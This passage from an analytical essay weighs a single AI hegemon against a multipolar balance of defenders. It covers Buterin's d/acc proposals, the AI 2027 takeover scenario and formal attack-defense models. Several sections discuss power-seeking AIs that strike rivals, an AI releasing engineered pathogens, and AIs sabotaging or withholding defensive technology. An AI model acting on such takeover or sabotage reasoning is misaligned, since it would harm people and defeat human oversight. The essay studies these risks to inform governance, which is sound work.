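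He therefore distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and rely on it to behave well. He ran online polls asking whether people would rather give one group a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it ten years for everyone. The polls covered three possible monopolists (a company, a government and an international body) on three platforms, and a majority chose delay in all nine. The polls were small and his followers are not typical of the public, so the results mostly show that even people who like technology may not trust any particular monopolist.

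However, Buterin doubts that a world of many rival AIs would stay balanced by itself. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network, and it took deliberate work to reduce the share of the most popular program, Prysm, from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. With AI that can improve itself, the strongest system might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. In 2023 his long-term answer was for people to merge with AI, first through brain implants and perhaps eventually by running their minds on computers, which would take much longer than putting in place defenses such as air filters.

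A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin 2025), proposes legal liability and, if that proves too weak, a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware. As Bitcoinist describes it, the chips in the most powerful machines would need fresh signatures from several international bodies every week. These bodies could withhold their signatures in an emergency, cutting the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. They would then be a governing coalition with one very large power, and someone would still have to prevent the manufacture of chips that work without the signatures. So even the leading advocate of decentralized defense sees a possible need for some central control over the largest computers.

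### If the leader's AI improves, so does everyone else's

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In 2030 it releases a dozen engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin questions the assumption that nobody could resist. In the scenario, the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He estimates that such measures could together make airborne diseases 10 to 20 times less transmissible.

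These defenses would protect more than a few enthusiasts only under three conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security and not take orders from the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defenses at the same time. It also must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks governments can still choose local control by combining locally developed systems with open-source software, instead of all depending on a single contractor. He is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts, because he expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it. To resist manipulation, people would have AI on their own devices that was loyal only to them, so someone facing a superhuman persuader would have an adviser almost as clever. He cites a Taiwanese app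 that checks links and rumors on the user's phone. If time ran short, it might be enough to equip only the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

Meeting all three conditions would do less to stop a terrorist group, which could simply attack whichever city had the weakest defenses.

Buterin's preference for hardening over suppression also rests on how other countries would react. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a *security dilemma*, in which states that only want to be safe frighten each other into an arms race because each can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. A state that hunts for threats on foreign soil is bound to alarm its neighbors. A powerful AI could also take over a centralized policing system and use it to attack. Air filters pose little of this danger, but some kinds of hardening can help an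 attacker. For example, a country that had secretly immunized its own population could release a pathogen with much less fear of the consequences.

Buterin argues that building a hegemon removes everyone else's ability to respond if the hegemon goes wrong. He adds that political pressure would probably tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make it harder to keep safe. He is writing about misaligned AI, but the point applies equally to an obedient AI whose owner becomes a tyrant. He concludes that people should worry more about racing to beat China and less about openly available models, though he doesn't think releasing a model openly justifies pushing the frontier faster. He would also like a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Armed forces would press for an exemption, but he thinks they must not get one because he considers military-related actors the main source of risk.

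### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo agrees that building a single AI hegemon isn't the only path. He points out that societies police murder instead of armoring everybody. Buterin had largely conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor. They therefore disagree mainly about how many threats are, like murder, better handled by policing than by protecting every potential victim.

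The murder example supports policing more than it supports a hegemon. Countries mostly police murder on their own territory, without a world authority. This works because a murder in one country rarely endangers people in another, and because society survives the murders that police fail to prevent. Neither is true of an engineered pandemic, so the argument for worldwide enforcement would return if a threat were as hard to protect people from as murder and as contagious as measles.

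Kokotajlo's more serious objection is that the second-strongest AI may not belong to an independent actor. He expects the leading companies to buy, absorb or crush their competitors during rapid progress, perhaps with the government's help. Good defenses might then stop a sudden, decisive attack but not prevent defeat in a longer war. He says France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

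Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggests that even one country's army could buy AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded all of it. If the AI were obedient, this would protect against a coup by the owner of one of the companies. It would do little against a coup by a president with lawful command of the whole army, unless some of the systems were less than fully obedient and would refuse an unlawful order.

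Abram Demski, also replying on Kokotajlo's page, points out that in *AI 2027*, AI would produce all the defensive technology and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or could supply a poor version. Demski concludes that Buterin's plan needs a far more multipolar world than the scenario describes. Even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

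Obedient AI wouldn't hold back defenses on its own initiative, but a company that made most of the world's vaccines and security software could order its AI to keep the best versions for the company's friends. AI systems trained in similar ways may also share a weakness and all fail to notice the same attack. Defense therefore depends on how many independent owners and designs there are, and counting companies may overstate both.

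The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses in time even when they could. If defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI, he asks, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He adds that even Covid-19 didn't persuade governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

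Buterin can point to successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer, and he stresses that these took deliberate effort. But people had years to notice and correct the damage to the ozone layer, and they might have only weeks to respond to a new pathogen. Defense also has to be paid for. 80,000 Hours advertised a program that paid would-be founders of defensive technology companies 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. The program may produce useful inventions, but protecting whole populations would cost far more, and people who don't expect an attack have little reason to pay.

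### Deterrence without a central enforcer

After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in a Brighton hotel in 1984, it told her government that "we have only to be lucky once". Security experts call this the *defender's dilemma*, in which the defender has to stop every attack but the attacker has to succeed only once. If this were always true, striking first would usually be the best policy, and only someone powerful enough to punish everybody could keep the peace. But attackers face a dilemma of their own whenever others can detect an attack and punish them for it.

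Suppose an attacker gains *G* if an attack goes undetected and loses *L* if it is detected, which happens with probability *p*. The attacker's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so the attacker should expect to lose when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*).

A company thinking of stealing a rival's AI model might stand to gain $100 million if the theft goes undetected and lose $900 million in fines and business if it is detected. On average, the theft loses money once the chance of detection exceeds 100/(100 + 900), or 10 percent. The company can expect to gain $50 million if that chance is 5 percent, but to lose $100 million if it is 20 percent. The victims and their allies therefore don't need to detect most thefts, as long as the penalty is large compared with the prize. Much of that penalty can come from customers, banks and trading partners who stop dealing with the thief, and none of them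 has to be a hegemon.

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied this kind of attacker, which they called a *covert adversary*. It is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to get caught. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants would follow the rules or that they would do anything. A system that only has to deter covert adversaries can let some cheating through, provided it detects enough of it.

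Detection also becomes more likely as an attack grows. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich observed in 2009 that a defender may need to notice only one sign of an intruder. If an operation takes 20 steps and each has an independent 5 percent chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Involving more people also raises the chance of detection, because any of them might talk.

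Obedient AI weakens this protection. An AI that does what its operator intends won't go to the police or the newspapers, so a plot that once needed 50 accomplices might need none. If automation reduced the company's theft from 20 risky steps to 5, the chance of detection would fall to about 23 percent. That would still deter the theft, but no longer by a wide margin. Investigators would also have AI, which might make each remaining step riskier.

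For residual attackers, who don't care about punishment, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so they have some reason to try unless detection is certain. Buterin also thinks an engineered plague would be impossible to trace to whoever released it. If so, *p* could be very low for the weapon that worries people most, and even attackers who feared punishment might take the risk.

An attack may also destroy whoever would have punished it. Suppose the prize and the penalty stay the same, but the chance that anyone is left to impose the penalty is only one in ten. The expected penalty drops from $900 million to $90 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter the attack rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent, so a 23 percent chance would no longer be enough. This is why submarines that could survive a first strike mattered so much in the Cold War.

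Punishers suffer losses even if they survive. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, and each victim may hope that someone else will punish the offender. A hegemon could solve this by punishing offenders itself, but no one could seriously penalize the hegemon, so *L* would be close to zero for its own crimes. It might not be restrained even if those crimes were certain to be detected.

Herd thinks the reasoning fails once someone has superintelligence. It assumes that the victims survive the attack and can punish the attacker, and that they can monitor the places where someone might prepare one. A superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody had planned for and build factories underground or in space, where rivals couldn't see them. It also wouldn't need human collaborators, and a ruthless owner with assets out of rivals' reach would have little to fear from retaliation. Like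 Herd's earlier argument, this one assumes that someone could build on a large scale in secret. The balance might also last if the holders of less advanced AGI enforced a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Would several AIs of similar power exist?

A balance of power needs several actors strong enough to check one another. Whether they exist depends largely on how quickly AI can improve itself compared with how far the nearest rival lags behind the leader. Suppose the rival is three months behind and each AI's capability doubles at a constant rate. The leader is about 40 percent more capable if doubling takes six months, but more than 8,000 times as capable if it takes a week, since 13 doublings fit into three months.

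Early writers on superintelligence often imagined an AI doubling its abilities within hours or even seconds, because they assumed it could think at the speed of a computer chip. The language models that companies have built produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, and training a successor has commonly taken three to six months. Each equal improvement in a model's ability to predict text has also required multiplying the computing power and data, so returns to scale diminish. Chips and power plants take months or years to build. These limits suggest slower self-improvement and closer races than those writers imagined.

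But the evidence comes from AI that companies train in long, separate runs. A system that learned new skills as it worked, as people do, could improve between runs, and engineers can already change the software around a model much faster than they can train a new one. It's hard to say how much AI could improve in these ways.

Even a large lead in intelligence doesn't make an actor dominant until it uses that lead to disable its rivals. Hacking would probably be the quickest way, because an intruder could delete a rival's model or introduce errors that nobody noticed for months. A biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare, and winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take longer. In a close race, the rivals would meanwhile be improving and would have AI nearly as capable to defend them.

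Better computer security and protection against disease make it harder for a bad actor to take over, but they also make it harder for a well-meaning leader to disarm the others or stop a bad actor. Buterin considers a race dangerous because someone may win it by a wide margin, but a follower that races to stay close reduces the leader's chance to dominate. Whether this benefit justifies the risk that both sides will skip safety precautions depends on how bad one thinks a hegemon would be.

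A leader could also win gradually, by growing a little faster than everyone else. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, land supports people and research, which help an empire conquer more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but staying ahead of other people is much harder because they see what is happening and unite. The leader may be able to beat any one of them but not all of them together, and long games often settle into two alliances of roughly equal strength.

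This effect is stronger in games than among governments, because players can talk instantly and usually care only about winning, while governments have often had slow communications and many other concerns. AI systems might coordinate more easily than governments, which would make alliances quicker to form. They would also help a large power stay united, because it could replace officials who have their own ambitions with copies of one obedient system. The limits that bureaucracy and corruption have put on empires might largely disappear.

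Alliances can also collapse suddenly. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), an essay from a history blog, explains that states have an interest in opposing the leading power only while they can still contain it. Once they can't, each does better by siding with the leader and hoping to keep some independence as a client, as happened in Italy after Rome beat the coalitions against it. If the hegemon later weakens, the same calculation favors opposing it again. A multipolar world could therefore look stable until shortly before it ended, especially if one AI company's progress suddenly convinced everyone else that it would win.

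The leading powers might also decide not to oppose each other. Kokotajlo expects that OpenBrain and DeepCent, the American and Chinese companies in *AI 2027*, could together hold nearly all the power, and that a deal between them would exclude the rest of the world. For everyone else, that would be much like living under a hegemon.

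## Mathematical models of attack and defense

The arguments for a hegemon and for many defenders both rest on claims about quantities, such as how much effort an attacker needs to find a gap, how long a defense takes to build, and how big a lead must be before nobody can catch up. Nobody has measured these for advanced AI, so no model can yet forecast who would win. Models can still show which quantities matter most and, sometimes, that an argument needs an unstated assumption.

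### What happens when both sides get better

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defense can shift a great deal as both sides invest more, even if nobody invents a new weapon. They describe each conflict with a *contest success function*, a formula that takes what the two sides invest and gives the success the attacker can expect. On this view, if AI made everyone ten times better at finding flaws in software, the balance could change even though attackers and defenders gained equally. A fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending, such as 3:1, doesn't capture this shift, because it stays the same when both sides double their spending.

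One of their examples concerns *zero days*, flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort turns up one more flaw until none are left. If the program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender put in *A* and *D* units of effort respectively (neither more than *N*), the attacker can expect to acquire *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days.

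With 10 flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. This rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and to zero with ten, when the defender has found every flaw. Growing investment on both sides therefore favors offense at first and defense later. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already found almost everything the attacker finds.

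A break-in may need only one flaw, so the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed also matters. Suppose there are 10 flaws and each side independently finds each of them with probability *p*. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 10 is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

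| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

A rise in successful attacks during the first years of capable AI would fit this pattern, so it wouldn't prove that attackers will keep their advantage. The danger might not pass, though, because progress could stall while both sides are finding half the flaws. Even if progress continues, a society would first have to survive the years when more attacks succeed.

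Large programs also have far more than 10 flaws. If a program had 1,000 flaws and the defender had a 99 percent chance of finding each, the attacker would know of about ten that the defender had missed, and a break-in would be almost certain. To bring the risk below 10 percent, the defender would need a 99.99 percent chance of finding each flaw.

If the defender finds nearly every flaw, the risk of a break-in stays low however many attackers there are. Suppose that hundreds of groups search the same 10 flaws and together find them all. If the defender finds only 10 percent of the flaws, a break-in is practically certain, whereas a single attacker who also found 10 percent would have a 61 percent chance. But if the defender finds 99 percent, the risk stays just under 10 percent regardless of the number of attackers, because they are all looking for the same few remaining flaws. In the earlier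 arithmetic of residual attackers, the risk grew with the number of groups because each group's chance of success was treated as independent of the others'. The limit that near-complete hardening puts on the risk is probably the best mathematical argument for relying on many defenders instead of a hegemon, though it applies only where defenders can get close to complete coverage.

### Where complete coverage is possible

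Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land war. In their model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates its own. Suppose there are ten points to attack, the attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through at any of them, and only one unit can usefully fight at each. With one unit per side, the attacker sends its whole army to one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units per side, it attacks two points and gets 1.2 units through in total. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attackers get through.

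Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be safe there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. And the attack as a whole must achieve something if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose that a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, that each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, and that every missile that gets past them hits the ship. Each missile then has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of hitting the ship. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, an average of 0.9 will hit. If the enemy fires 100 and the ship fires 200 interceptors, an average of nine will hit. Adding missiles and interceptors together keeps favoring the attacker, because interceptors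 get in each other's way and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest asking what defenders would need to cover and whether they could cover all of it. A vaccine works against one pathogen or a group of related ones, and there may be no practical limit to the number of pathogens someone could design, so defenders who relied on vaccines alone might never cover them all. An air filter acts on whatever is in the air, so defenders would need to cover rooms rather than pathogens, and the number of rooms is finite. This favors defenses that work against unidentified threats, provided that they work well enough to make a covered room safe.

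Even for software, some of the model's assumptions understate the defender's chances and others overstate them. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they'll tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix whatever both have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may well have this effect. But programmers keep writing new code, and if they add flaws faster than defenders can remove them, the defense never catches up. The model also assumes that a flaw is fixed as soon as the defender finds it, whereas a hospital may take months to install a repair. It includes only one round of investment, so an attacker can't use an early success to weaken the defender's later efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth. The pattern might well change if the first break-in let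 someone disable everyone else's defenses.

### How long a lead is decisive

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a *lag-attack-defense model* to ask whether one superintelligence will come to dominate or several will share power. The model includes time, so it can account for the leader's head start. One AI leads, and another follows after a lag (*LT*). Each needs the same takeoff time (*TT*) before it can plan an attack or a defense. The leader then needs time to attack (*AT*), and the follower needs time to defend itself (*DT*). An attack permanently disempowers anyone who hasn't yet put up a defense.

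The leader can strike at time *TT* + *AT*. The follower, which starts later, is safe at time *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the leader prevails when

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The much-debated speed of AI takeoff matters in this model only through its effects on the lag and on the times needed to attack and defend. The inequality also favors the leader. If attack and defense take equally long, any lag lets the leader win, because the follower starts later and would have to defend faster than the leader attacks.

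Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which measures its spread. They give two numerical cases.

| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Probability that one actor prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 1 |
| mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

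In the case with the longer lag, the leader has time for ten attacks before the follower has started. In the other case, if an attack takes 30 days, for example, the follower is usually safe after 18.

The 0.3 percent probability in the second row depends on how confident one is about the inputs. With a standard deviation of ten days for the attack time and five for the lag, it would be about 14 percent. The leader's chance is also very sensitive to the average lag. With the original standard deviations, it rises from 0.3 percent at 15 days to 50 percent at 27 days and 99.7 percent at 39 days.

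Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both defense time and lag to exceed attack time, and either condition would be enough for one actor to prevail. They regret this because they think several superintelligences would be safer. If only a tenth of AIs shared humanity's values, a single winner would have a one in ten chance of sharing them, but a large population would include some AIs that took humanity's side. They acknowledge that prolonged conflict among the AIs could cancel this advantage.

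### From power-seeking AIs to human operators

The analysis above assumes AIs that seek power for themselves and attack as soon as they can. When people direct the AI, the inequality shows only when the leader could dominate. A government might choose not to, or might fear that its rival would launch nuclear weapons before the attack was complete. If only one leader in ten would take the opportunity, a probability of domination near 1 falls to about 0.1.

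The need for people's cooperation could also lengthen defense time more than attack time. A company may need customers and regulators to approve a defense, whereas an attack might need only a few people to give orders to obedient machines. But people can start defending themselves before they have advanced AI, by fixing software and installing filters, and the model doesn't account for this. A follower that is 12 months into an 18-month defense when its AI arrives has only six months left.

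The argument about the tenth of AIs that share humanity's values is also less persuasive if AIs are obedient. A large population of them would then reflect a mix of good and bad operators. This mix is better than handing everything to one randomly chosen operator if the good operators can restrain the bad ones, but much worse if one bad operator can kill everyone.

For misuse by small groups, the defender usually has the better AI instead, and the attacker lags. The defense is ready at time *TT* + *DT* and the attack at *LT* + *TT* + *AT*, so the attack comes first only if *LT* + *AT* < *DT*, and a longer lag helps the defender. If it takes 36 months to protect most buildings and a small group needs six months to prepare an attack, the group's AI must be at least 30 months behind the AI the defenders started with. Restricting access to the most advanced models could lengthen this lag, but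 restrictions that left a single company or country in the lead would make its dominance more likely.

### Is six months too long?

These terms make it easier to judge the dispute between Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson over a six-month lag. Kokotajlo accepted that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, such as using a bioweapon, if it prepared carefully. But he worried that the lag might let the stronger AI think of a strategy the defenders hadn't considered or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson was less worried because he expected a takeover to take years.

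Davidson is right that physical construction slows an attacker, but it may slow the defender too. Rearranging the inequality shows that the follower survives if its lag is shorter than *AT* − *DT*, attack time minus defense time. The examples below are illustrative, with times in months.

| What attack and defense require | Attack time | Defense time | Longest lag the follower can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
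| Both need only software | 1 | 1 | none |
| Attack needs new factories, defense mostly software | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Attack needs new factories, defense needs equipment in most buildings | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Both need equally slow construction | 36 | 36 | none |

Davidson's conclusion therefore requires both that takeover takes years and that defense is at least six months quicker than attack. The second condition seems plausible if the attacker has to build an army of robots while the defender only has to secure the computers that run its power grid, but doubtful if the attacker can use a pathogen and the defender has to refit a country's buildings.

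Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the period of rapid progress. In the third row of the table, shortening the lag from six months to three would save the follower. He didn't expect companies to stay that close in a useful way, because he thought the extra work needed to make an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. If all the AIs already do what their operators want, much of that delay disappears. A careful operator might still lose time to a ruthless one by testing its systems or refusing risky uses.

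The model leaves out his worry about strategies nobody has considered. It assumes that once the follower has carried out a defense, no later attack can succeed. If a smarter attacker can keep finding ways around finished defenses, the follower is never permanently safe, and the lag matters for as long as the gap in ability lasts. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense in AI-related matters, while Davidson took the prospect of workable defenses as a reason not to merge everyone's efforts into one AI project. Much of their disagreement is about whether a defense can ever be finished.

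### When easier conquest might help

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a working paper first posted in 2021, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that a stronger offense can sometimes leave states better off overall. "Anarchy" here means the absence of any authority above states. In their model, which extends one by the political scientist James Fearon, states are best off when defense has a large advantage, worst off when neither side has much of one, and somewhat better off again when offense has a large advantage.

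Two identical states each have an income of 1 per period and spend a share *a* of it on arms. They also dispute some issues worth *v*, which they split equally while they are at peace. A factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values income in the next period compared with income now. Dividing by 1 − *d* turns a regular income into its total value over an endless future, so with *d* at 0.9 an income of 1 is worth 10. Permanent peace is then worth

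(1 − *a* + *v*/2)/(1 − *d*).

A state that attacks wins with probability *p*. If it wins, it takes all of the disputed issues, stops paying for arms, and gains territory that it values at *t* per period, at a war cost of *c* per period. The loser gets nothing from then on. The expected value of attacking is

1 − *a* + *p*(*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *t*))/(1 − *d*).

Setting the two values equal gives the lowest chance of victory at which attack pays:

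*p* = (*d*(1 − *a*) + *v*/2)/(*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *t*)).

For example, let *d* be 0.9, *v* 0.2, *t* 0.5 and *c* 0.2, and let each state spend 20 percent of its income on arms. The threshold is 0.82/1.35, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of victory exceeds 61 percent. Bressler and colleagues describe the offense-defense balance with a number *m*, the ratio of defending to attacking forces that gives each side an even chance of winning. With equal arms, the attacker wins with probability *m*/(*m* + 1), which passes 61 percent when *m* reaches about 1.5. If arms cost 40 percent of income instead, the threshold falls to 47 percent and *m* only has to reach 0.9. A state might then attack even though defense has a slight advantage, because arms take up so much of its income in peacetime.

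On the left side of the U, states must spend more to deter each other as offense gets easier, so peace is worth less until one of them prefers to fight. The right side has two causes. First, extra arms do the most to decide a war when the balance is even, so states spend heavily on them. Doubling an attacker's arms raises its chance of victory from 50 to 67 percent if *m* is 1, but only from 91 to 95 percent if *m* is 10. Second, wars are shorter when offense is strong. Bressler and colleagues assume that each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), so a war takes 11 operations on average if the defender has a tenfold advantage, two if the sides are even, and 1.1 if the attacker has a tenfold advantage.

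A decisive war can be better than an armed peace because conquest ends anarchy, leaving one state with nobody to deter. In the worked example, when arms cost 20 percent of income, peace is worth a combined 18 to the two states, while war leaves a total of 15.1, counting the loser's future as zero. When arms cost 40 percent, peace is worth only 14 and war leaves 14.7. Bressler and colleagues compare this to a price war that ends in a monopoly, and they cite the unification of Japan around 1600 as a historical case.

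They don't recommend war. They note that states are best off with strong defenses, that joining together voluntarily would be better than conquest, and that leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be short. Some of their assumptions favor the conqueror. The winner never has to spend anything on controlling the people it has conquered, there is no third state that might join the weaker side, and there is no chance that the winner will rule badly. If policing the conquered people took a tenth of the winner's original income from the next period on, the total after the war would drop from 14.7 to 13.8, and the costly peace would be preferable.

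The argument is much weaker for weapons that destroy rather than conquer. If a war leaves nothing worth ruling, *t* is zero, and the war's cost to the winner may be high. With *t* at zero, *c* at 0.5 and arms back at 20 percent of income, the threshold is 0.82/0.6, which is more than 1, so attacking would leave a state worse off even if victory were certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the *Pyrrhic victory condition* and suggest that nuclear weapons may create it. When it holds, two ordinary states stay at peace whatever the offense-defense balance.

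Residual attackers don't want territory, and they may be seeking the ruin that makes victory worthless to a state. A successful attack by a terrorist group also doesn't unify the surviving states. They still have to arm against each other, and the next group can still attack. So for misuse by small groups, the U has no right side, and making offense easier only makes things worse. The model gives some support to the case for a hegemon that ends an expensive rivalry between major powers, but it doesn't show that conquest would end the danger from everyone else.

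### Why one ratio is not enough

Bressler and colleagues assume that the offense-defense balance is the same whichever state attacks. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception in the field. The essay mainly criticizes people who expect defensive technology to bring safety by itself. Its author thinks peace depends more on alliances and other statecraft.

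The essay imagines two rival countries. Countryland lies on open plains, and Nationplace is mountainous. If Countryland attacks, it must spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defense, so the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If Nationplace attacks, it needs to spend only a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense, a balance of 1:6 that favors offense. Multiplying the two gives a *compound balance*, an idea the essay takes from Glaser and Kaufmann:

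3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2.

The result favors offense for both countries. Attacking takes Countryland a lot of resources, but defending itself takes twice as many, so it may prefer to strike first. Nationplace is good at defense, as its mountains suggest, but it is even better at attack.

Suppose Countryland then builds walls that improve its own defense from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It hasn't dared to use them on Countryland because the disease would spread back across the border, a fear the walls remove. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is the square root of 3 × 0.02, or about 1:4, so the system as a whole favors offense even though defense has become stronger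 in one conflict.

The essay leaves open whether balances should be combined by averaging. Averaging is probably wrong where one attack could be catastrophic, because a very safe border doesn't make up for a very dangerous one. The compound balance can also mislead. For example, a hegemon might be able to attack any of its neighbors at 1:6, while a neighbor that attacked the hegemon would face odds of 20:1. The compound balance would be 20:6, which seems to favor defense strongly, yet the hegemon could conquer any of them. The compound balance compares how attractive attacking and defending are, so it can favor defense even when some countries aren't safe.

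These complications mostly concern major powers, any of which might strike first. According to the essay, it makes sense to treat society as the defender throughout in a case like bioterrorism by a lone individual. The narrower lesson for small groups is that a defense that protects one country can move the danger to another, or remove someone's reason for holding back. Air filters and vaccines that spread to every country would not have this effect, or would have much less of it than defenses that protect only one.

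### When the leader has little left to gain

A head start in time can grow or shrink independently of an advantage in ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training an AI gets cheaper. Training a system to classify images from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Cheaper training has an *access effect*, since more people can afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, since the same budget buys a better system. The largest investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they stay ahead and discover new abilities first, even as older abilities spread.

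If performance has a ceiling, followers catch up as leaders approach it, because each improvement gains the leaders less. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can hardly do better than the student. If the abilities that matter for conflict have ceilings, a leader's chance to become a hegemon may be temporary.

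How close the two must be to the ceiling is a separate question. We can return to the example of the 10 software flaws and assume that the leader is better than the follower at finding them. The figures are illustrative.

| Flaws the leader finds | Flaws the follower finds | Chance that the leader can break in | Chance that the follower can break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 99.7% | 40% |
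| 99% | 90% | 65% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 10% | 1% |

In the middle row the follower is only nine percentage points behind, but the leader is still about seven times as likely to get into the follower's systems as the follower is to get into the leader's. The follower's own nearly complete defense protects it more than the narrowing of the gap does. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that in direct competition, such as trading or lawsuits, a slight edge can bring most of the rewards. They add that a leader may use its early success to gain customers and economies of scale that outlast its technical advantage. Leaders have also tended to increase their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap again wherever the ceiling is still far off.

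A ceiling has a less welcome effect on misuse by small groups. Once a widely available model can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, that person gains little from a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their more advanced systems to protect everyone, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker systems can exploit them. They warn that biotechnology may favor offense so heavily that even a superior model wouldn't be enough for defense. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such abilities while only a few large developers have them.

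## The historical record of dominant powers and balances

In the 1970s, researchers began to study whether international order needs a dominant power, starting with trade and money. Britain led the world economy in the late nineteenth century and the United States led it in the middle of the twentieth. Trade and currency exchange were unusually open in both periods, and the Great Depression fell between them. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Depression was so deep and long because no country kept its markets open in bad times, continued lending abroad and supplied cash in a panic. In his account, Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but raised its tariffs instead.

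Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs exactly one stabilizer. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, explain that he drew on the economist Mancur Olson's work on *public goods*, benefits that people enjoy whether or not they help pay for them. Everyone would like someone else to pay for clean air, for example, so groups tend to supply too little of it. But a country so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost will pay even if nobody else does. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, discusses this *theory of hegemonic stability*, the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

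These writers use "hegemon" loosely, to include Britain in 1890 and the United States in 1950. Neither could enforce security rules on every other state, so their record is only indirect evidence about a power that could.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state writes the rules to suit itself, and that its position then erodes as the cost of defending it rises and rivals acquire its technology. In the past, a great war has usually resolved the mismatch between the old rules and the new distribution of power, and the winner has written new ones. If Gilpin is right, a hegemon that suppressed misuse would only postpone a war between major powers, unless AI let it stop rivals from ever catching up.

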